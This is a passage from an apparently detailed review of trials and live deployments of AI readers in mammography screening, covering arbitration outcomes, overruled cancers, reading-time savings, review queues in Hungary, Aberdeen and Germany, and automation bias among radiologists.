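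Arbitrations rose much more at centre 1 because of its rules. Centre 2 already arbitrated every proposed recall, so replacing the second reader with AI added only the cases that the AI alone flagged and removed those that only the second reader had flagged. At centre 1, the human second readers could see the first reader's opinion, whereas the AI decided without it and disagreed more often.

The extra disagreements may have spared some healthy women a recall. In the human arm at centre 1, roughly 750 women were recalled without arbitration because both readers wanted to recall them. The published rates imply that the figure was only about 360 in the AI arm. More proposed recalls therefore went to arbitration, which may be why the recall rate at centre 1 fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, while centre 2's barely changed.

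### What happened to the early cancers

The case for a sensitive AI reader rests largely on the interval and next-round cancers, because these are the ones it could detect earlier. The next table shows what happened to them at arbitration. The numbers of women are derived from the published percentages.

| | Marked before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (136), two humans | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 38% |
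| Interval cancers, human and AI | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) | 27% |
| Next-round cancers (235), two humans | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 43% |
| Next-round cancers, human and AI | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) | 24% |
| Found at original screening (352), two humans | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 93% |
| Found at original screening, human and AI | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) | 93% |

Arbiters kept 31 of 124 early cancers (25%) in the AI arm and 21 of 51 (41%) in the human arm. After arbitration, the AI arm had ten more early cancers than the human arm and one fewer of the cancers found at the original screening, a net gain of nine.

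The new arbiters in the human arm also decided not to recall 26 women whom the same centres had recalled years earlier and found to have cancer. Some disagreement between panels is therefore normal even without AI, so a simulation that reuses one panel's decisions gives a falsely precise answer.

Arbiters did not dismiss the AI's flags indiscriminately. They rarely overruled it on cancers that people had found at the time, but they could not pick out the early ones:

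| Women flagged by the AI | Number flagged | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The first two totals are estimates from the published shares of women whose images the AI marked. They include some women at centre 1 whose cases did not go to arbitration because the first reader agreed with the AI.

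For early cancers, the arbiters were about as likely to dismiss a correct flag as a false one, a d′ of roughly zero. They recalled about a quarter of the early cancers flagged by the AI, far less than the 63% that Marinovich and colleagues estimated for interval cancers in Western Australia. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Australian AI produced many more disagreements.

Lowering the arbiters' threshold for recall would not solve the problem. If arbiters had accepted every AI flag, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more without it, or about 25 false recalls for each extra cancer. Their actual recalls in the AI arm included four false recalls for each cancer.

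Live consensus meetings in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial also recalled a smaller share of the women whom only the AI had flagged (4.6%) than of those whom only one radiologist had flagged (14.2%), according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*.

### The 93 overruled cancers

In AIMS, arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues compared the AI's marks with the true site of the cancer, which experts had outlined for 84 of the women.

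For 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. For another 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one place without cancer. Four women had more than one cancer, of which the AI had marked one. For the remaining 36, it had not marked the cancer.

The study counted all 93 as correct AI recalls because each woman had cancer. But an arbiter who saw only harmless tissue in the marked area in one of those 36 women may have judged that area correctly. If she had been recalled, the clinic might still have found the cancer, since further imaging can cover more than the marked area, but the AI's mark would not have pointed to it. When Warren and colleagues required the mark to be in the right place, the AI's sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

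False marks may have led arbiters to dismiss some of the correct ones. Women with overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it. An arbiter who has just rejected two marks may be less inclined to take a third seriously. But cases with several false marks may instead be harder to read, in which case removing those marks would not stop the cancer from being overruled.

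Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbiters, who had them for 75% of the cancers where they overruled the AI, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A cancer that has changed little in three years can look harmless next to the previous image, and an arbiter who knows that the AI does not analyse earlier mammograms has a reason to overrule it.

The arbiters said that earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cancers with such images, compared with 60% of all cases in the AI arm that had them. The images therefore do not seem to have been unusually influential in the overruled cancers. They probably also helped arbiters dismiss many of the 2,307 false flags, so hiding them could do more harm than good.

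Warren and colleagues suggest letting the AI analyse earlier mammograms, reducing its false marks, showing a confidence level for each mark, and telling readers which of the AI's past flags turned out to be cancer. In Google's account of the study, Xi and Golden emphasise trust and better explanations of the AI's decisions. These might have helped with the 24 women whose only AI mark was on the cancer. For the 36 whose cancer the AI had not marked, a more trusting arbiter would have recalled them because of a flag that did not point to the cancer.

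### How much reading time does AI save?

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of initial human readings, but extra arbitration takes up some of the time saved. Warren and colleagues report that reading time would fall by 36% at centre 1, 44% at centre 2 and 40% overall, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. The savings calculated from the counts in their paper are smaller.

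At centre 2, the AI removes 22,583 readings and adds 567 arbitrations, equivalent in workload to 2,835 readings. The net saving is 19,748 readings, or 34% of the original workload, which was 45,166 readings plus 2,558 arbitrations, equivalent to 57,956 readings in all. The same calculation gives 33% at centre 1 and 34% for the two centres together.

The methods section does not explain the higher figures. Dividing the net saving by the initial readings alone, without the time the human arm spent on arbitration, reproduces all three. At centre 2, for example, 19,748 divided by 45,166 is 44%. The figures were probably calculated this way, which inflates the result most at centre 2, where arbitration already took up much of the time.

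In the companion study, Kelly and colleagues included arbitration in the original workload. They also included the women whose images the AI could not process, who would still need two human readers. They estimated a 32% saving across five services. Adding those women to the arbitration study's figures lowers its overall saving from 34% to about 31%.

The five-reading assumption comes from an older British study, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading 25 seconds. In Aberdeen, however, an arbitration takes about twice as long as a reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in Norway a reading takes 41 seconds on average and a consensus discussion 132 seconds. Two or three radiologists take part in each discussion, so it uses about as much staff time as eight readings.

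| Cost of one arbitration | Saving at centre 1 | Saving at centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings | 43% | 43% |
| 5 readings | 33% | 34% |
| 8 readings | 24% | 27% |

AI still saves time in every row. At centre 1, an arbitration would have to take as long as about 18 readings to cancel the saving. But the time saved may not go to the staff who take on the extra arbitration, because some services use radiographers for initial readings but not for arbitration. Such a service could reduce its radiographers' workload while giving its scarcer senior readers more than twice as many cases to arbitrate.

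Halving the number of initial readings may do little to ease a staff shortage. Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's 16 breast centres, so replacing one reader with AI would free 4.5%, or 3.3 full-time years of work across the country. If the share of cases going to consensus rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra discussions would take 1.2 of those years.

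More recalls would add much more work, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. A rise in the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than the AI saved. The AIMS results are encouraging in this respect, since the extra arbitrations did not lead to more recalls.

### Could fewer cases go to arbitration?

The simplest way to limit arbitration is to raise the AI's operating point. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) compares 13 studies. In an Australian simulation, a stricter setting reduced the increase in arbitration from 305% to 113%. In a Danish one, it reduced the increase from 78% to 38%, but also lowered detection from 5.5 to 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women.

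Replacing the second reader with AI does not have to increase arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI produced 21% fewer consensus discussions than two radiologists, and detected 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 4.5. This is the best evidence that a well-chosen operating point for the AI can avoid a surge in arbitration. However, a second radiologist also read every mammogram in the trial, so the consensus groups did not have to decide cases with only one human opinion.

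In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues simulated a cautious alternative in which the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that a woman does not need recall.

The AIMS figures allow a rough estimate of the reading time this would save. The first reader and the AI both cleared about 87% of the women, which leaves some 5,800 for a second human reading. If the number of arbitrations stayed at the human arm's level and each took as long as five readings, total reading time would fall by about 37%. That is slightly more than the 34% from simply replacing the second reader, because disagreements with the AI would not lead to extra arbitrations.

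On these figures, the rule would also be fairly safe. The first reader and the AI had both passed only three of the 352 cancers found at the original screening. But the rule would give up most of the AI's potential to find cancers early, since an AI flag would lead only to an ordinary second reading. The second readers would also see a very different mix of cases, about 8% of them cancers, and might change their thresholds.

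Other researchers would let the AI decide the cases it can classify most confidently and have radiologists read the rest, as in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Danish simulation in which the AI cleared the cases with the lowest scores and recalled those with the highest, while two radiologists read the cases in between. Compared with ordinary double reading, this approach reduced readings by 63% and recalls from 2,898 to 2,357, but found 779 cancers instead of 791.

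The Victorian researchers tested a similar arrangement. It cut human readings by 81% and arbitrations by 68%, and found 25 more cancers. These reductions are much larger than from replacing one reader, but they require that no human look at most of the mammograms. Hovda and colleagues doubt that current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act would permit this. The simulations also reuse decisions that radiologists made while reading unfiltered mammograms, and they might decide differently if they saw only the uncertain ones.

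Warren and colleagues mention the option of keeping people involved in every clearance and letting only cases with the AI's highest scores bypass arbitration. This would stop arbiters from mistakenly dismissing obvious cancers, but arbiters in AIMS overruled the AI on only 13 cancers that the original screening had found. It might also catch many of the 80 early cancers if the AI scored them highly enough, but the published results do not include those scores. The Swedish MASAI trial used a less strict version, in which radiologists recalled women in the top 1% of AI scores unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

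Arbiters could also have options other than recalling a woman or giving her the all-clear. Warren and colleagues suggest offering some women an earlier screening or a different type of scan. In AIMS, arbiters overruled the AI on 2,400 women. About one in 30 of them had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with about one in 120 of all the women analysed. That risk may be too low to justify an immediate recall for an unconvincing mark, but high enough to make a three-year wait questionable.

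## What happens when the reviewer sees only cases the AI has flagged?

Reviewers dismiss nearly all the flags. In Hungary and Scotland, AI checked the mammograms of real patients whom two readers had already cleared. Reviewers there recalled 1.5% to 4% of the flagged women and found roughly one cancer per 100 cases reviewed. A German system yielded about nine per 100, probably because its AI flagged far fewer cases and fewer readers had checked them first. None of these studies has yet established how many cancers the reviewers dismissed.

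### Three phases in Hungary

Ng and colleagues describe the introduction of Mia as an additional reader at the four sites of MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider. The arbiters who reviewed the cases Mia flagged read an average of 25,000 mammograms a year, about twice as many as the other readers.

In the first phase, which began in April 2021, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flagged cases from one site and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. In the second phase, three arbiters independently read all 1,024 flagged cases from four sites, and one of them then made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. They recalled 22 women, 13 of whom had cancer. The second phase also covered the first site from April 2021, so the two sets of results overlap and should not be added together.

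Live use began in July 2022, with each arbiter deciding cases alone. By the end of January 2023, the arbiters had reviewed 1,186 cases and recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer. This raised the number of cancers the clinic found from 238 to 249, an increase of 5%, and the number of women it recalled by 4%. Across the second and third phases, the additional reviews found 24 cancers. Of the 18 whose type was recorded, 15 were invasive.

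Before live use, the clinic raised the AI's operating point so that its staff could handle the number of reviews. The share of women flagged fell from 11.2% to 7.4%, which meant about 600 fewer reviews. The arbiters found 0.9 cancers per 100 reviews, down from 1.3, although a stricter setting should have raised this rate. That difference could easily be due to chance. The arbiters also recalled 4.0% of the women they reviewed, up from 2.1%, and PPV fell from 59% to 23%. These changes are harder to attribute to chance.

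Working alone may have made the arbiters less strict, since in the second phase a doubtful recall had to hold up against two other opinions. It may also have been easier to recall a woman on a weak suspicion in live use, because she heard nothing until the extra review was finished. In both pilot phases, the women had already received the outcome of the double reading, so a recall meant withdrawing an all-clear. The ordinary readers also found more cancers per 1,000 women in live use than in the second phase (14.9 against 13.8), perhaps leaving fewer for the arbiters to find.

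### Aberdeen's stopwatch

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used a later version of Mia between February and October 2023. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom routine reading had not recalled. De Vries and colleagues report that panels of two or three senior readers recalled 55 of them, and that 11 had cancer. The review increased cancers found by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. The PPV of these extra recalls was 20%, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls at the centre.

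Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. The other four were DCIS, three of them high-grade. The centre's own arbiters had already dismissed four of the 11 cases in ordinary arbitration, and the AI's flags led to a second review.

More than a third of the 17,421 women screened were left out and could not have benefited from the AI. The images of 4,992 women never reached it because an old coding error logged the imaging software out after 30 minutes without activity. Another 1,260 women had mammograms that the AI was not designed to read, and smaller exclusions accounted for the rest. A well-run service would not have the software fault again, but it would still see women whose mammograms the AI was not designed to read.

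A member of the study team timed the panel's reviews with a stopwatch:

| Time spent on the case | Cases reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 (0.8%) | 3 | 0.4 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 1.1 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 (16.7%) | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 (31.3%) | 2 | 12.5 |
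| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 (50.0%) | 0 | 0 |

Recalls and cancers were more common among cases with longer reviews, but the panel might not have found more cancers by spending longer on every case. Readers naturally spend longer on a worrying image, and two or three people need time to agree on a recall.

The panel spent about 12 hours on the 1,335 timed cases, estimated from the midpoint of each time range. Two or three people were present, so each cancer found took between two and three hours of staff time, not counting the clinic appointments of the 55 women recalled. This is a modest amount of time for a programme short of senior readers.

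De Vries and colleagues estimated that combining these live reviews with their simulated, cautious use of AI as second reader would cut the number of human readings by up to 31%, the study's best-known figure for saved work. That figure is based on one person reviewing each extra flag, but the real panels had two or three people. With two reviewers the saving falls to 25%, and with three to 19%. Counting readings treats a 20-second look at an outlined spot the same as a full reading, so the saving in time could be larger than 19% or 25%.

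### Quick judgement or habit?

The panel dismissed 1,290 women's flags, and the researchers recorded why:

| Main reason for not recalling | Share of dismissals |
|---|---|
| No notable change since earlier mammograms | 53.6% |
| Marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier breast surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

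De Vries and colleagues conclude that the senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. Much of the evidence fits this. The AI had outlined the suspicious area, so the readers did not have to search for it, and an experienced reader can often see within seconds that a spot looks the same as it did three years earlier. The panel also had earlier mammograms, which Mia did not take into account.

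The panel's quick decisions included seven recalls made within 30 seconds. Three of those women had cancer, a PPV about twice the panel's average. The panel spent more than a minute on each of 130 other cases. People who had stopped paying attention to the flags would be less likely to vary their pace in this way. With two or three readers present, one could also object if another was too hasty.

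Habit could still explain some of the dismissals. The panel found one cancer for every 122 flags, so its members could easily have learned to expect that the next flag would be false. A reader who relied too heavily on that expectation would also make most decisions quickly and recall few women. The recorded reasons don't show whether this happened, because someone who glances at the previous image expecting no change will probably report none. Even a careful reader can wrongly report no change, since some cancers grow slowly.

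Most of the Aberdeen panel's quick dismissals seem more likely to reflect efficient expertise than carelessness, but even a few careless ones would matter. If 0.5% of the 841 women dismissed within 30 seconds had a visible cancer, the panel would have missed more cancers at that speed (four) than it caught (three).

Month-by-month recall rates would help distinguish the two explanations. Faster reviews alone would prove little, because readers also get quicker as they learn which harmless features the AI tends to mark. A stronger test would be to add cases with known cancers to the flagged set and check whether the panel recalls them.

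### Asking the same radiologist again

In the German PRAIM study, the AI's prompt went to the same radiologist who had just called the mammogram normal. The radiologists changed their verdict in nearly half of these cases.

Eisemann and colleagues report on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two readers used the AI software. The software rated 3,959 of these women's mammograms as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these cases, a radiologist had called the mammogram normal and received a prompt from the software. Radiologists accepted 1,077 prompts, which sent the cases to a consensus conference. The conferences led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

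Accepting a prompt is a smaller step than recalling a woman, because colleagues discuss the case at a conference before anyone contacts her. They turned down half the cases that radiologists sent them this way, but 24% of the prompts still ended in a recall, compared with about 4% of the flags in Aberdeen and in live use in Hungary.

The German radiologists also spent longer on these cases than the Aberdeen panel did on most of its flagged cases, but their recorded time probably includes the initial reading as well as the second look.

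Some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues say would otherwise have been missed might have been found anyway, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and could have sent the case to the conference by marking it. The number of additional cancers is probably not much lower than 204, though, because the study's overall comparison suggests a gain of about one cancer per 1,000 women, and the prompted cases account for 0.8 per 1,000.

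### How fair was the German comparison?

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The worklist showed radiologists which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those quickly in the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They did this because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one viewer did not display well in the other during consensus conferences.

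Because of this reading-behaviour bias, the AI group contained more easy cases. The AI had tagged 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A direct comparison would therefore tend to understate how many cancers the AI helped to find.

When the researchers learned of the problem, they replaced their planned analysis with a method called overlap weighting. It first estimates how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. It then gives the most weight to mammograms that could have gone either way, and little to those from readers who almost always or almost never used the AI. The adjustment made a large difference:

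| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and a 2.5% lower recall rate (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Before adjustment, it found about 8% more cancers but recalled 16% more women. The finding that AI improved detection without increasing recalls therefore depends heavily on the adjustment.

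There are good reasons to trust the method. Eisemann and colleagues chose it after simulating the bias and checking which techniques recovered the right answer. In a placebo analysis, where the AI should have had no effect, the estimated difference was only 0.8%. Several other adjustment methods gave similar results.

But the method treats all mammograms without a normal tag alike, whether the AI rated them slightly or highly suspicious. Of these mammograms, 3.7% were rated highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If that gap persisted after weighting, it would make the AI group's results look somewhat better than they should. A randomised trial would not have needed such corrections.

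More than half of the adjusted gain was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 cases per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the additional DCIS may be overdiagnosis and some may be disease that would have become invasive. They expect two to three years of follow-up to help tell these apart.

### When people suspect what the AI calls normal

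In PRAIM's AI group, consensus conferences also reviewed 8,032 cases that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women, of whom 20 had cancer, a PPV of 1%. These cases accounted for a quarter of the AI group's conferences but only 1.2% of its cancers.

The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the AI group's adjusted recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. Its detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6% higher. Screening would have missed those 20 cancers, which people found because they disagreed with the AI.

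Seeing a normal tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully and miss some cancers. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged mammograms. The AI group found 20 among 154,891, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. These numbers are small, however, and since the radiologists chose which viewer to use, the normal-tagged cases in the two groups may have differed.

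### Why did the German prompts yield so much more?

The next table compares the additional reviews in the three countries. For Germany, a review is a prompt shown to a radiologist, and a recall is one that followed the consensus conference.

| | Share of women reviewed | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers | PPV | Cancers per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, first pilot | 10.6% | 396 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 1.5 |
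| Hungary, second pilot | 11.2% | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 59% | 1.3 |
| Hungary, live use | 7.4% | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 23% | 0.9 |
| Aberdeen | 12.4% | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Germany, prompts | 0.9% | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38% | 9.1 |

Cancers per 100 reviews is a better guide than PPV to how well a queue uses the reviewers' time, because PPV depends more on how strict the reviewers are. The first Hungarian arbiter had a perfect PPV, but could have achieved it by recalling only the six most obvious cases.

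The German advantage comes partly from who had already read the mammograms. In Hungary and Aberdeen, two readers and sometimes an arbiter had already removed the cancers they could recognise, so a smaller share of the cases in the queue were cancers. In Germany, a prompt could appear after only one radiologist had called the mammogram normal. The other reader might not have seen it yet, or might already have found it suspicious.

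Results from Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial support the idea that the earlier readings matter. Its consensus groups recalled 86 women whom the AI had flagged and both radiologists had passed, and 19 of them had cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The groups recalled 4.6% of such women, which implies about 1,870 reviews and about one cancer per 100 reviews. This yield is almost the same as in Hungary and Aberdeen, even though the Swedish trial used different software and mixed these cases with ordinary disagreements.

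Single reading, the norm in most American practices, should leave more cancers for the AI to flag. Kim, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers*, describe one practice where the AI flagged 2,296 of 40,532 examinations that had not led to a recall. A specialist thought 130 of the flagged examinations might contain a missed cancer, and the practice found 41 cancers. The yield was 1.8 cancers per 100 reviews, about twice that in Aberdeen.

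A much larger American study, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), gives a less certain figure. Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations. If a specialist agreed with the AI, the original radiologist heard the concern and made the final decision. After the system was introduced, the detection rate rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

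But the radiologists had also begun using AI during their first reading, and Louis and colleagues could not separate the two effects. If the specialist reviews accounted for the entire increase, they would have yielded about 1.2 cancers per 100 reviews.

Filtering by people cannot explain all of the German result, since the American yields are still far below nine per 100. How readily each system flags cases also matters. The German system rated only about 1.5% of all mammograms as highly suspicious, whereas Mia flagged 14.6% in Aberdeen, more than the 13% expected from older mammograms at the same centre. The vendor had recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but there was no time.

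Both teams using Mia worked out what a stricter setting would have done:

| | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers | Cancers per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live setting | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 0.9 |
| Hungary, stricter setting | 457 | 24 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Aberdeen, live setting | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Aberdeen, stricter setting | 896 | 45 | 10 | 1.1 |

In Hungary, the stricter setting would have removed 729 reviews of lower-scoring flags. Those reviews led to 24 recalls but detected only one cancer. In Aberdeen, 449 such reviews led to ten recalls and also detected one cancer. A centre with few senior readers could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere.

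These calculations assume that reviewers would make the same decisions in a shorter queue with a higher proportion of cancers. Reviewers might become more willing to recall women, as people tend to report targets more readily when they are more common. The calculations also count only the cancers that reviewers recognised. If reviewers wrongly dismissed other cancers among the lower-scoring flags, a stricter setting would prevent better reviewers from finding them.

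The German software also had the advantage of being able to compare a mammogram with earlier ones when these were available. Over half of the Aberdeen dismissals were for lack of change since the previous visit. Software that made this comparison might have avoided flagging many of those women, but it might also have failed to flag some slow-growing cancers.

Software companies helped write most of this research. Employees of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which developed Mia, co-wrote the Hungarian and Aberdeen papers, and employees of Vara, which makes the German system, co-wrote PRAIM. Kheiron is now part of DeepHealth, according to University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The larger American study had nine authors, all of them DeepHealth employees, shareholders or consultants, and the smaller American study is on DeepHealth's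 website.

The studies differ in how far they guarded against the vendor's influence. In Aberdeen, public money funded the work, the researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, and the vendor could not enter the workspace where they analysed the data. The PRAIM team has published its data and code. Outsiders cannot check the larger American study in the same way, because DeepHealth keeps its data and code private.

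### How many cancers did the reviewers dismiss?

Ng and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.4% for Hungarian screening with the additional review. This is the share of known cancers that the whole programme found, not the share of AI-flagged cancers that the arbiters recognised. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so few missed cancers could have come to light.

De Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers. In Germany, radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts, and consensus conferences dismissed another 536 cases that radiologists had accepted. Eisemann and colleagues say that rejecting the prompts may have spared women needless tests or missed chances to find cancer early.

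Earlier studies allow a rough estimate of how many cancers follow-up might find among the 1,290 women dismissed in Aberdeen. In Norway, about 13 of every 1,000 women dismissed at consensus had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. In AIMS, about 33 of every 1,000 women on whom arbiters overruled the AI had an interval or next-round cancer. If the Aberdeen rate fell between these two, between 17 and 43 of the dismissed women would eventually receive a diagnosis. The 11 cancers the panel found would then be 20–39% of the total. The panel's share of the cancers that a reviewer could have recognised would be higher, because some of the later ones would have been invisible at the time or outside the area the AI had marked.

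## Do final reviewers defer to the AI or discount it?

Final reviewers in real screening have mostly discounted AI flags, but readers in experiments have often followed wrong AI advice. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls over-reliance on a machine "automation bias" and the rejection of its output "algorithmic aversion". The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments and the screening programmes gave people different tasks and different reasons to trust the AI.

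### Readers also follow each other

Readers influence one another even without AI. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with second readers who could not, using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader wanted to recall her about 2.3% of the time either way.

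Radiologists call this kind of copying "alliterative error", a term from a 1967 book on mistakes in radiology. Across all screenings, second readers disagreed with 38.6% of first readers' recalls when blind to the first reader's decision and 33.0% when not. Second readers who were not blind reviewed 39,407 such recalls, so the gap amounts to about 2,200 recalls that they would have disputed if blind. Those cases would have bypassed arbitration, except at centres that also arbitrated recalls that both readers agreed on.

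Letting the second reader see the first opinion seems to have led to more false alarms. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first opinion and 3.96% when it was hidden. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was almost identical (82.6% and 82.4%).

However, most centres either always blinded the second reader or never did, so the comparison is partly between centres. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although they decide before there is a second opinion to influence them. This gap is more than half the size of the gap among second readers (4.73% against 5.18%). First readers may judge differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion, but centres with stricter or more experienced readers may also have tended to choose blinding.

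The difference in agreement is harder to attribute to differences between the centres. Second readers who could see the first opinion did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared, as they would have if they were just more inclined to recall women in general. At the six centres that used both methods, blinding was also associated with fewer recalls. But blinding was not randomly assigned, even at those centres, so Cooper and colleagues describe the result as an association.

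In the Dutch series in which the second reader worked blind in alternate months, the recall rate was lower when second readers could see the first opinion. There were also more interval cancers (2.1 per 1,000 screenings, against 1.5 when they worked blind). Dutch second readers therefore appear to have gone along with their colleagues' all-clears, which English readers did not do.

### The case that people follow the AI too readily

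Concern about automation bias in mammography began with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises research in which wrong CAD prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had recognised without help. It also cites a population-scale comparison in which readers had an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. A change in readers' threshold alone would not explain that gap.

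The best-known experiment with AI advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
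|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but following the suggestions was more reasonable than it looks. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist could reasonably have believed that the AI was right 90% of the time. If the radiologist was right 80% of the time and the two made independent mistakes, the AI alone would be right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and the radiologist alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so switching to the AI's grade when they disagreed would make sense. But the AI was right in only 28 of the 40 later cases. At that accuracy, the figures become 14% and 24%, and the radiologist should have kept their own grade.

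The experiment therefore shows how strongly people respond to an adviser they have learned to trust, but not how often they would follow a real system's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes this limit. A wrong grade also matters less than a wrong recall decision, because two neighbouring grades can lead to the same decision.

Later experiments have found smaller or more mixed effects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, wrong AI estimates did not significantly lower the accuracy of trainees' BI-RADS grades but led to worse choices about what to do next. The researchers grouped the grades into benign, intermediate and malignant, so they did not count some one-grade shifts that Dratsch and colleagues would have counted as errors.

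AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that a team in Milan led by Filippo Pesapane secretly changed 30% of an AI system's suggestions by one grade. When six radiologists saw the suggestion first, they gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 36.1% of altered cases. When they saw it only after judging the case themselves, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

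The radiologists later repeated the task with heatmaps, coloured overlays that indicate which parts of the image influenced the AI. Both rates fell to between 17% and 18%. But all six used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### A missing mark can mislead more than a false one

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham, used a real AI system's mistakes rather than invented ones. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women's mammograms that it had wrongly flagged.

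For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Without AI, the readers had found most of these women suspicious.

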